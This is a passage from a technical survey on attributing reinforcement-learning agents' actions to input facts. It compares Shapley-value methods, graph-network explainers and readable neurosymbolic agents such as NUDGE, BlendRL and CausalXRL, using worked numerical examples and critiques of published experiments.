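The two approaches assign different credits for agents A and B. Agent A unlocks the door with probability 0.9 when the player has the key and the door is locked, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Agent B uses the same two probabilities, but the higher one applies when the lamp is in the hall. Suppose the player has the key in half the states and the door is locked in half, independently, and the lamp is in the hall exactly when both are true. The agents then act alike in every state they encounter. In a state where all three facts hold, the credits for "unlock door" are as follows.

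| Averaging | Agent | Key | Lock | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | A | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.354 |
| Conditional | B | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.354 |
| Marginal | A | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0 |
| Marginal | B | 0 | 0 | 0.638 |

Conditional averaging gives the lamp the most credit even for agent A, which never reads it. From the lamp alone, one can infer that the player has a key and the door is locked, and so predict the action.

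Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that conditional averaging can give credit to a feature the policy doesn't use, but they prefer it for two reasons. First, marginal averaging runs the policy on impossible states, where its output may be meaningless. Second, neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, so marginal averaging's guarantee of zero credit for unused inputs rarely applies. Beechey and colleagues add that the framework works with either kind of averaging and that the choice may depend on the user.

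The second reason is weak, because the problem isn't limited to inputs that have no effect. If the lamp moved agent A's probability by 0.01, conditional averaging would still give the lamp about 0.35. The first reason is a real concern for any trained network. But agents A and B differ only in states that break the link between the lamp and the other two facts, and such states never occur in this game. Conditional values depend only on what the policy does in states it visits, so they can't distinguish two agents that act the same way in those states. Marginal values can distinguish them, but only by using the impossible states. A safer test is to change the game so that the lamp and the door are unrelated.

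A causal version of Shapley values, which Beechey and colleagues suggest for future work, would still give some agents the wrong credits. It reveals causes before their effects. If the key and the lock determine whether the lamp appears, both agents get credits of 0.319 for the key, 0.319 for the lock and 0 for the lamp. These credits are right for A but wrong for B, because the causal order in the game differs from the causal order inside B.

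### Approximating the values

For a single action, an investigator can sample random orders instead of using them all. With 20 facts, 1,000 orders take about 19,000 runs of the policy. If a fact's credit is 0.8 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, the estimate of its average credit has a standard error of about 0.013.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, presents FastSVERL, a method for explaining many actions. It trains two extra networks without changing the agent. The first learns v(C). It receives a state in which a special value replaces every hidden feature, and is trained to predict the policy's probability for an action. Since it can't distinguish states that share the visible features, its best prediction is the action's average probability across those states, which is the conditional average that SVERL needs.

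The second network outputs the credits for all features at once. Its training picks random subsets C and reduces the squared error

$$\Big(v(C) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C} \phi_i\Big)^2$$

The Shapley values give the smallest average error when the subset sizes follow the right distribution and the credits are constrained to add up to v(F) − v(∅). The network's outputs don't automatically meet this constraint, so a final step spreads any shortfall equally over the features. Explaining outcomes requires another network for the expected return.

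On a small version of Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact values fell below 0.01 for each network tested. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical mistake of 0.1, which is a quarter of the key's credit in the running example. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second. FastSVERL also reached low errors on a version with 15 features and more than 100,000 states, for which exact values could still be computed.

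The experiments then moved to games too large for exact calculation. The table shows how many training updates the networks needed for action probabilities.

| Features | States (at least) | Updates for first network | Updates for second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

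The amount of computation hardly changes as the game grows, but nobody can check these credits against the truth. The final losses are a poor substitute for that check. The first network's losses were between 0.0036 and 0.0038, which look small partly because they are averaged over all 81 possible guesses. If the policy always picks one guess, a network that gave every guess a probability of 1/81 would already have a loss of about 0.012. The paper treats a second-network loss near zero as a sign that the network has learned to explain the first one, but exact Shapley values can have a large loss when facts interact. In the running example, the exact credits of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 are wrong by 0.4 for four of the six partial subsets, such as the key alone.

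A variant drops the first network and, whenever training needs v(C), uses the policy's output in one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. On the small game, this halved total training time and gave credits as accurate as those trained on exact values of v(C). In a large game, though, the only recorded state that matches a given subset may be the one being explained, and the subset would then seem to determine the action completely.

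FastSVERL can also train alongside an agent that is still learning. The credits stayed fairly accurate when the explanation networks made 10 or 50 updates for each update of the agent, but errors rose sharply when they made only one or two. The researchers didn't record the computing time or the hardware they used.

### When the players are triples or nodes

All of SVERL's and FastSVERL's experiments use a fixed list of features. Replacing the features with triples or nodes changes the Shapley game in several ways, most obviously in how long it takes to compute. Twenty facts have 1,048,576 subsets, which take about 17 minutes to evaluate at a millisecond per run. Thirty facts, the average for Yu's TextWorld graphs, would take 12 days. Sampling orders of the facts solves this problem, but not the others.

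The number of facts also varies from state to state. FastSVERL's second network has one output per feature, so it cannot assign credit to a new triple. A graph network with one output per node or edge could replace it, but this remains untested.

A list of triples also doesn't state which facts are false. Conditional averaging over triples would use all visited states that contain the known ones, including states that contain other triples too. Suppose that when the key, the lock and the lamp are present, the agent unlocks the door with probability 0.9 if no enemy is near and never does if one is. If a third of the visited states with those three facts also have an enemy, the average probability is 0.6 even when all three facts are known. The remaining 0.3 is due to the absence of an enemy, which isn't a player. Making every possible triple a player would fix this, but the belief graph in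 GATA has 98,010 possible triples. A remedy that needs less computation would be to add one player that stands for "nothing else is true".

Deletion avoids the problem, since the full graph gives 0.9 by definition, but it produces many graphs that describe impossible states. Suppose five of the 20 facts are the only records of where the player and four objects are. Only one subset in 32 keeps all five, so in 97% of the subsets the player or at least one object has no location. Shapley values therefore depend mainly on such graphs, while removing one fact at a time creates only a few of them.

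The credits also depend on how the graph records a fact. Suppose it contains both (player, has, key) and (key, in, inventory), and the agent needs only one of them. The lock's credit then rises from 0.4 to 0.533, and the two key facts get 0.133 each. The key now appears to matter half as much as the lock, although the agent behaves the same way in the game.

If Shapley values are computed for nodes, an edge is present only when both of its nodes are. When an action depends only on the "has" edge between the player and the key, each of those two nodes gets half the credit. The player's node gets a share of the credit for every relation it is part of, so it will tend to rank high in most states, whatever the reason for the action.

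### Shapley values that follow the edges

Several methods use the graph's connections to reduce the number of subsets or make them more realistic. They assume that nodes influence each other along edges. This assumption suits a message-passing network, but a policy can also combine unconnected facts in its readout or softmax.

The oldest of these ideas is the Myerson value. According to *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review of the subject, Roger Myerson proposed in 1977 that a disconnected group should be worth the sum of its connected parts:

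$$v^G(S) = \sum_{T \in \mathcal{C}(S)} v(T)$$

Here 𝒞(S) is the set of connected parts of S. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game. It is also fair in the sense that adding an edge changes the values of its two ends by the same amount. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) shows that C-Shapley gives the Myerson value when it includes connected subsets of every size. The paper also states the underlying assumption that disconnected groups of features have additive effects.

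The running example violates that assumption. If we measure v as the gain over 0.1, the key and the lock are each worth 0 alone. The two facts share no node, so they are also worth 0 together, and the Myerson values are all zero even though the action's probability rose by 0.8. If the graph joins the key to the lock, each gets 0.4. If it joins them only through the hall, all three must be present, so each gets 0.267, even though the policy ignores the hall.

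*GStarX* (2022) argues that the Myerson value suits graphs better than the Shapley value because it uses their structure. In response to criticisms of the Myerson value, the paper adopts the Hamiache–Navarro value instead. The running example suggests that ignoring the structure can be safer for policies with a global readout.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) scores whole sub-graphs. Its method, SubgraphX, removes nodes step by step in a tree search and looks for the connected sub-graph with the highest Shapley value. Each candidate sub-graph counts as one player, and each nearby node outside it counts as another. This works well for the two keys if they belong to one connected sub-graph, because the pair gets the full 0.8. SubgraphX hides a node by setting its features to zero and leaves its edges in place, because the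 paper argues that graph networks are very sensitive to changes in structure. RoboBallet's obstacle nodes have no features, so this would give every obstacle a score of zero.

To save time, SubgraphX includes only players within k steps of the sub-graph, where k is the number of layers in the network. It keeps everything farther away at zero. In the running example, it would therefore hide the lock whenever it tested the key, and vice versa, so both would score 0.

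On molecules with about 25 atoms, the method took 77.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 16.2 for GNNExplainer and 865.4 for the method without the distance limit. At 77.8 seconds each, explaining every action in a 500-action episode would take almost 11 hours. The method's positive fidelity was 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer.

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) scores nodes and features together. To explain the output at a target node, it hides other nodes by cutting all their edges, and hides the target node's own features by setting them to the dataset's average. If a distant node loses its connection to the target node, the method restores one shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it average features. It then estimates the credits with a weighted linear regression on many graphs altered this way.

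Using averages this way assumes that the features are independent and the network is roughly linear. An agent would never have seen a "locked" flag with an average value of 0.3, because the flag is always 0 or 1. To save time, Duval and Malliaros also test features only with every other node hidden, and nodes only with all features present. Suppose the target is the door, "locked" is one of its features and the key is a neighbouring node. The "locked" feature changes nothing without the key, so it gets 0 and the key gets 0.8. This breaks the symmetry axiom, because the feature and the key are equally necessary.

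Like SubgraphX, GraphSVX ignores nodes that are more steps from the node being explained than the network has layers, because they can't affect a classifier's output at that node. But the network-defence agent of Sandoval and colleagues puts the scores for all hosts through one softmax, so a distant host can lower the probability of an action even if none of its messages reach the host the action targets. Ignoring distant nodes is therefore valid for explaining the action's score before the softmax, but not its probability.

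Duval and Malliaros also added irrelevant nodes to a citation graph and showed that GraphSVX rarely selected them. They compared average attention weights to confirm that the network itself ignored these nodes, and found 0.11 for the added nodes and 0.15 for the others. This is weak evidence, because a node's attention weight is a poor measure of its influence.

Newer methods need much less computing time. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a compact model to the network's outputs on subsets of nodes, then calculates the credits from that model. For a molecule with 14 atoms, it computed Myerson values in 0.76 seconds, while the exact calculation took 168.9 seconds. The average cosine similarity to the exact values was 0.965, but only three molecules were small enough to check, and cosine similarity does not detect errors in the values' overall scale. The method also estimates interactions between pairs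 of nodes, which could distinguish a key and a lock from two interchangeable keys.

The published tests of SubgraphX and GraphSVX use classifiers, and *TN-SHAP-G*'s Myerson test uses molecules. Kailas and colleagues compared explainers on reinforcement learning policies but didn't include a Shapley method. It is therefore an open question whether Shapley values over nodes or triples are faithful for agents.

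Their robot teams would be a good place to start, because exact Shapley values need at most 32 runs per robot. Every robot is also linked to every other, so each subset is connected and the Myerson values equal the ordinary Shapley values. The policies produce continuous actions, so the Shapley values would divide each robot's mean action. An investigator could compare these credits with GNNExplainer's scores and the attention weights by removing the same number of top-ranked messages for each method.

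## Building agents whose decisions can be read from facts and rules

Investigators usually can't change the agent they study, but designers can build a policy from parts that people can read, such as rules over logical atoms or a sum with one term per node. The policy's computation then provides the attribution without a separate explainer. However, a score can be an exact part of that computation and still poorly explain why the agent acted as it did.

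### NUDGE: from objects to an action

NUDGE, the logic-based system of Delfosse and colleagues, chooses an action in four steps.

1. It turns a list of objects into atoms with probabilities.
2. It scores each rule by multiplying the probabilities of the rule's conditions. One rule is "jump if O1 is the agent, O2 is an enemy, and O1 is close to O2". With probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for the three atoms, the score is 0.144. NUDGE repeats this for every way of assigning objects to O1 and O2.
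3. It multiplies the scores by learned rule weights and combines them with a "soft or", which is close to the largest input when γ is small:

$$\mathrm{softor}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma \ln \sum_i \exp(x_i/\gamma)$$

4. A softmax turns the resulting values of the actions into probabilities.

The rules come from a search guided by a trained neural policy. The search starts with short rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules whose actions agree best with the neural policy's. Reinforcement learning then sets the weights.

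The weights are an essential part of the policy. In Loot, a game of collecting keys and opening chests, NUDGE scored 5.66. The same rules with every weight fixed at 1 scored 0.51, about as much as random play, so readers can predict little of what the agent will do from the rules alone.

Delfosse and colleagues compared NUDGE with neural agents that received the same lists of objects. Compared with a neural agent trained with PPO, NUDGE scored higher on 3Fishes, varied less on GetOut, and learned faster on Loot, three games designed to need reasoning. With rules from an expert, it also beat the neural agent DQN on the Atari game *Asterix* and roughly matched it on *Freeway*. The gaps were largest when the games changed.

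| Game | What is different | Random | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes-C | Colour, not size, shows which fish to eat | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut+ | Larger world with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot-C | Chests have different colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| Loot-hard | The agent must also reach an exit | 1.2 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

In the first three games, the agents had trained only on the original version. For 3Fishes-C, the researchers replaced the atom for size in NUDGE's rules with one for colour. Being able to make this edit is an advantage of readable rules, but the neural agent got no equivalent help. On Loot-hard, the difference between the two scores is smaller than the standard deviation of either.

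### What the gradient of an atom measures

To explain an action, NUDGE computes the gradient of the action's value with respect to each input atom. In GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. In one state the agent goes right, and the atoms with large gradients include "the agent doesn't have the key" and "the key is to the agent's right". Delfosse and colleagues interpret this as the agent's reason for going right.

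They also computed gradients for a neural agent in the same state. The highest scores were 1.22 for the key's horizontal position, 1.21 for its horizontal velocity, 1.10 for the enemy's vertical velocity and 0.77 for the door's horizontal position. They call this a worse explanation because the key's velocity is irrelevant and the agent's own position is not among the highest scores. This judges the explanation by its plausibility, but the gradient may still be correct. If the key never moved in training, the network had no training signal to ignore the key's velocity, and it may be sensitive to that velocity in a way that never affects play. The paper shows NUDGE's explanations for a few example states and doesn't score them with removal tests.

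The gradient has a more basic problem when atoms are uncertain. Suppose a rule unlocks the door if the player has the key (probability 0.9) and the door is locked (probability 0.2). The rule's value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

| Atom | Probability | Gradient | Fall in value if the atom is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| has(player, key) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| locked(door) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the less certain fact gets the higher score. The lock's higher score means that the value would rise fastest if the agent became surer about the lock, not that the lock supported the action more than the key did. Multiplying each gradient by the fact's probability gives the effect of removing that fact, which is the same for every condition in a rule. When all the conditions are nearly certain, the gradients are nearly equal, and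 the problem disappears.

The soft or reintroduces the problem with interchangeable keys. How much credit each key gets depends on the smoothing setting γ. Suppose the rule's value is 0.9 with the brass key and 0.8 with the iron key, because the detector gives the iron key lower confidence. At γ = 0.01, almost the whole gradient goes to the brass key's atoms. At γ = 0.1, 73% goes to the brass key's atoms and 27% to the iron key's.

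NUDGE also takes the gradient of the action's value before the final softmax, which leaves out the competing actions. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from *Kangaroo*, an Atari game about climbing ladders. One rule moves the player up if it is on a ladder on the same floor, and another moves it right if a ladder on the same floor is to its right. The probabilities are 0.9 for being on the same floor, 0.3 for being on the ladder and 0.8 for the ladder being to the right. That gives "up" a value of 0.27 and "right" a value of 0.72, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. We can use these numbers to calculate the gradients before and after the softmax.

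| Atom | Gradient of the value of "right" | Gradient of the probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Player beside the ladder | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| Player and ladder on the same floor | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Player on the ladder | 0 | −0.21 |

Being on the ladder doesn't change the value of "right", but it affects the probability of "right" as strongly as being beside the ladder does, because it raises the value of "up". Differentiating the final probability would capture this effect with almost no extra computation.

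### Names that don't match the computation

People interpret a rule by the names of its atoms and actions, and a name can be wrong even when the rule works. In 3Fishes, the agent should eat the smaller fish and avoid the bigger one. NUDGE's published rules for this game include "down_to_dodge" (weight 0.445) and "up_to_eat" (weight 0.601). Both have the same conditions, that the other fish is bigger than the agent and on its left. Delfosse and colleagues added the purposes to the action names for clarity, but the same facts can't be a reason both to flee a fish and to eat it, so at least one of the names is wrong.

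An atom's name can mislead too. In BlendRL, a language model writes the functions that compute the atoms' probabilities. One function printed in the appendix, "close_by", applies a sigmoid to the distance between the player and an object. A sigmoid rises with its input, so the function returns 0.5 when the two are touching and almost 1 when they are far apart. The experiments may have used a different version. An explanation that cites "close_by" is reliable only if the function used does measure closeness, and the quickest way to check is to move the object and watch the probability.

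### BlendRL: when the neural part decides

BlendRL adds a neural policy to the rules, because quick reactions are hard to write as logic. The neural policy sees pixels, the rules see objects, and a weight β between 0 and 1 mixes their action probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid s)$$

A second set of rules determines β. In *Kangaroo*, these rules favour the neural policy when a monkey or a coconut is close, and the logic policy when nothing is around.

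| Game | DQN | Neural PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo* | 2,696 | 790 | 3,058 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,794 | 837 | 64 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| *Donkey Kong* | 253 | 2,080 | 122 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

BlendRL beats the other agents on all three games, but the comparison puts NUDGE at a disadvantage. Shindo and colleagues deliberately left some abilities out of the instructions for writing rules, such as punching monkeys in *Kangaroo* and shooting in *Seaquest*, to see whether BlendRL's neural part would supply them. NUDGE used the same incomplete rules but had no neural part to supply the missing abilities.

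For the same reason, the rules can't explain why the agent punches. Suppose a monkey is close, the neural policy has weight β = 0.9 and punches with probability 0.8, and the logic policy never punches. The agent then punches with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, all of it from the neural policy. The blending rule explains why the neural policy had most of the weight, but not why that policy gave punching a high probability.

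The monkey can still affect the action through the rules. If deleting the atom closeby(player, monkey) lowers β to 0.1, the probability of a punch falls by 0.64, to 0.08. The atom has this effect even though it appears in no action rule and the neural policy still receives the monkey's pixels. BlendRL's logical explanations use only the gradient of the logic policy, so they miss this effect. Shindo and colleagues report that when the neural policy has priority, the logical explanation may omit a nearby monkey. The neural policy's heat map highlights relevant objects but is very noisy.

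The formula at least splits an action's probability exactly between the two policies. If the neural policy's weight β is 0.6, and "right" has probability 0.2 under the neural policy and 0.9 under the rules, the neural policy contributes 0.12 and the rules contribute 0.36. The rules supply three quarters of the action's probability despite their smaller weight, so β alone is a poor guide to which policy chose the action.

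BlendRL can also use a language model to turn the cited facts into prose. According to one of these explanations, the agent went right towards a ladder, which is "crucial for ascending to the upper floors" where the joey might be. The policy contains no such purpose, but the language model had received a description of the game that mentions the joey, along with the facts and the action.

### Mining the facts behind an action

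The previous two systems turn objects into atoms, while the agent in *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a knowledge graph. It plays TextWorld cooking games, using commands such as "slice potato with knife". A graph network first picks a type of action, such as "take", "cut" or "cook". A rule then picks the command by counting facts.

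To find the facts to count, they recorded 300,000 decisions by a neural agent and replaced particular objects with a placeholder, so that (potato, in, player) became (object, in, player). They scored each fact e for each action type k:

$$I_k(e) = \mathrm{freq}_k(e) \cdot \log\frac{1}{\mathrm{freq}(e)}$$

Here freq_k(e) is the share of states with an action of type k that contain the fact, and freq(e) is its share of all states. A fact scores highly if it is common when the agent cuts something and rare otherwise. For "cut", four facts passed the threshold:

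| Fact | Importance |
|---|---|
| (object, in, player) | 1.70 |
| (object, needs, sliced), or diced or chopped, to match the command | 1.67 |
| (object, part of, cookbook) | 1.01 |
| (object, is, uncut) | 0.98 |

The agent picks the command with the most supporting facts in the graph. If the player holds an uncut potato and the recipe needs it sliced, "slice potato" gets four points, while "dice potato" and "chop potato" get three each. Deleting (potato, needs, sliced) produces a three-way tie, so the agent chose slicing over dicing or chopping because of this fact. The fact ranks second by mined importance, because importance measures how strongly a fact is associated with cutting in general. Each fact that passes the threshold adds one point, whatever its importance. The difference in points is therefore a better attribution for a particular command than mined importance.

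This works only for the second step. The graph network chooses whether to cut the potato or cook it, so explaining that choice requires an explainer, as with any other graph network. A test that deletes a fact should run both steps, since the deletion may change the type of action.

On new games, the hybrid agent earned all the points at the two easiest levels, compared with 83.8% and 68% for the neural agent it had learned from. The two were nearly equal at the third level. On the hardest level's training games, the hybrid earned 65.5% of the points and the neural agent earned 100%. Adding random false facts equal to 20% of the graph cut the neural agent's score on those games to 38%, but the hybrid's only to 64%. This is good evidence that the hybrid's decisions depend little on facts outside its rules.

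### Additive graph networks and the nodes in between

An additive graph network gives up rules but keeps an exact split of its output, because it processes each node's features separately and adds up the results. In the version of Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, node j contributes

$$f(x_j) \sum_i \frac{1}{n_{ji}}\, \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1 + d(j,i)}\right)$$

where x_j is the node's features, d(j, i) is the number of steps between nodes j and i, and n_ji is the number of nodes at the same distance from i as j. The functions f and ρ are learned. The contributions add up exactly to the network's output, before any final nonlinear function.

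A node's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a hall connects a key to a door in a chain, f is 3 for the key and the door and 0 for the hall, and ρ leaves its input unchanged. The key's sum is 1 for itself, 1/4 for the hall and 1/3 for the door, so it contributes 3 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/3) = 4.75. The door contributes the same and the hall contributes 0, so the output is 9.5. Deleting the hall disconnects the key from the door, so each contributes only 3 and the output falls by 3.5 to 6, even though the hall's contribution was 0.

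Kor Sade and colleagues found a similar gap outside reinforcement learning, in a system that answers biomedical questions. For each question, the system retrieves part of a knowledge graph and gives it to a language model both as the additive network's summary and as text. When they kept only the 25 highest-scoring nodes in the text, the share of questions with a correct first answer fell from 29.3% to 21.2% on graphs that reach several steps from the starting nodes, a relative loss of about 28%. On one-step graphs, the loss was about 10%.

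The study attributes the damage to missing "bridge nodes", such as drug classes that connect a medicine to a protein. In the one question it examined closely, three nodes had about 60% of the total importance, and removing the low-scoring nodes split the top nodes into separate pieces. However, the test removed every low-scoring node, bridge or not, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from bridges. It also removed the nodes only from the text, not from the additive network. The language model may have been using facts that the network's scores didn't cover, as text-game agents can when they receive both a graph and a description.

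A policy could use an additive network to score its actions, but it would struggle when an action depends on both a key and a lock. Suppose the graph always has a player node with the feature "has key" and a door node with the feature "locked". The distances between nodes are then fixed, so gaining the key must change the score by the same amount whether or not the door is locked. The policy therefore cannot unlock the door with probability 0.9 when both features are true and 0.1 otherwise. Kor Sade and colleagues acknowledge that the additive design limits interactions between nodes. On the larger graphs, their network's result is 29.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best ordinary network.

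### CausalXRL: a readable model beside the agent

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) builds a readable model of a trained agent's behaviour without changing the agent. It records the agent's games and describes each moment with variables that experts chose. In the strategy game MicroRTS, these are mostly counts of units and buildings. For every pair of variables, a regression model estimates how one affects the change in the other when the remaining variables stay the same. The method draws an arrow between them if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. It can also calculate each arrow's strength in a single state.

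To test the model, they used it to predict the agent's actions from the variables with arrows into the action.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The test set included only states where the model had found a cause for the action, so the figures don't cover actions it couldn't explain.

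High accuracy wouldn't make the arrows a faithful attribution, because CausalXRL would draw the same graph for agents A and B in the game where they act alike in every state. Zhang and colleagues say that the graphs describe behaviour and aren't meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning. Some arrows aren't about the agent's choices. For example, the arrow from barracks to Light units partly reflects the game's rule that barracks produce them.

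The arrows also depend on the threshold. One of the paper's main examples is a trade-off between building Heavy and Ranged units, but in the overall graph, both arrows between the two types disappear when the threshold becomes stricter.

Eight experienced strategy-game players used the graphs to predict what would happen next. They answered all eight questions correctly with a causal graph, and four of eight with Shapley-based scores and a view of earlier states. Eight answers per condition is a very small sample. One sample question was which unit type would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units, and a participant could get the answer almost directly from the graph's arrows.

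### What readable agents cost

NUDGE can form rules only from the predicates someone supplies, which for GetOut cover object types, closeness, left and right, and whether the agent has the key. This restriction can be useful, since an agent with no atom for the lamp can't learn agent B's shortcut, but it also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that need a missing concept.

BlendRL shifts this work to a language model but doesn't eliminate it, since the prompts for *Kangaroo* already describe the policy in English, including an instruction to go right if the ladder is on that side. Given example rules from NUDGE, GPT-4o translated such instructions correctly in all ten trials for each game, but it failed every time without examples.

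NUDGE's reasoning module also needs memory that grows with the number of filled-in rules multiplied by the number of atoms. On *Seaquest*, this limited training to about 100 parallel games on one graphics processor. BlendRL represents the rules as a graph, so its memory use grows only with the sum of the two numbers, and more than 500 games fit.

Of the drawbacks of this approach, these experiments provide the least evidence about object detection, because the agents mostly got their objects from software built for the games. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a system that takes the screen as input, and evaluates its object detector separately from its policy. This helps with diagnosis because the system computes relations between objects with fixed formulas, so a false relation must come from a detection error or a badly chosen formula.

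Shindo and colleagues tested the effect of missed objects by hiding each object with a probability of 10% to 50%. BlendRL's returns fell substantially, partly because a hidden enemy can leave the logic policy in control at the wrong moment. The explanation would then be faithful but badly incomplete, as HEX-RL's can be when its graph is wrong. For example, it would cite the ladder but omit a hidden monkey, because the monkey was missing from the facts given to the rules.
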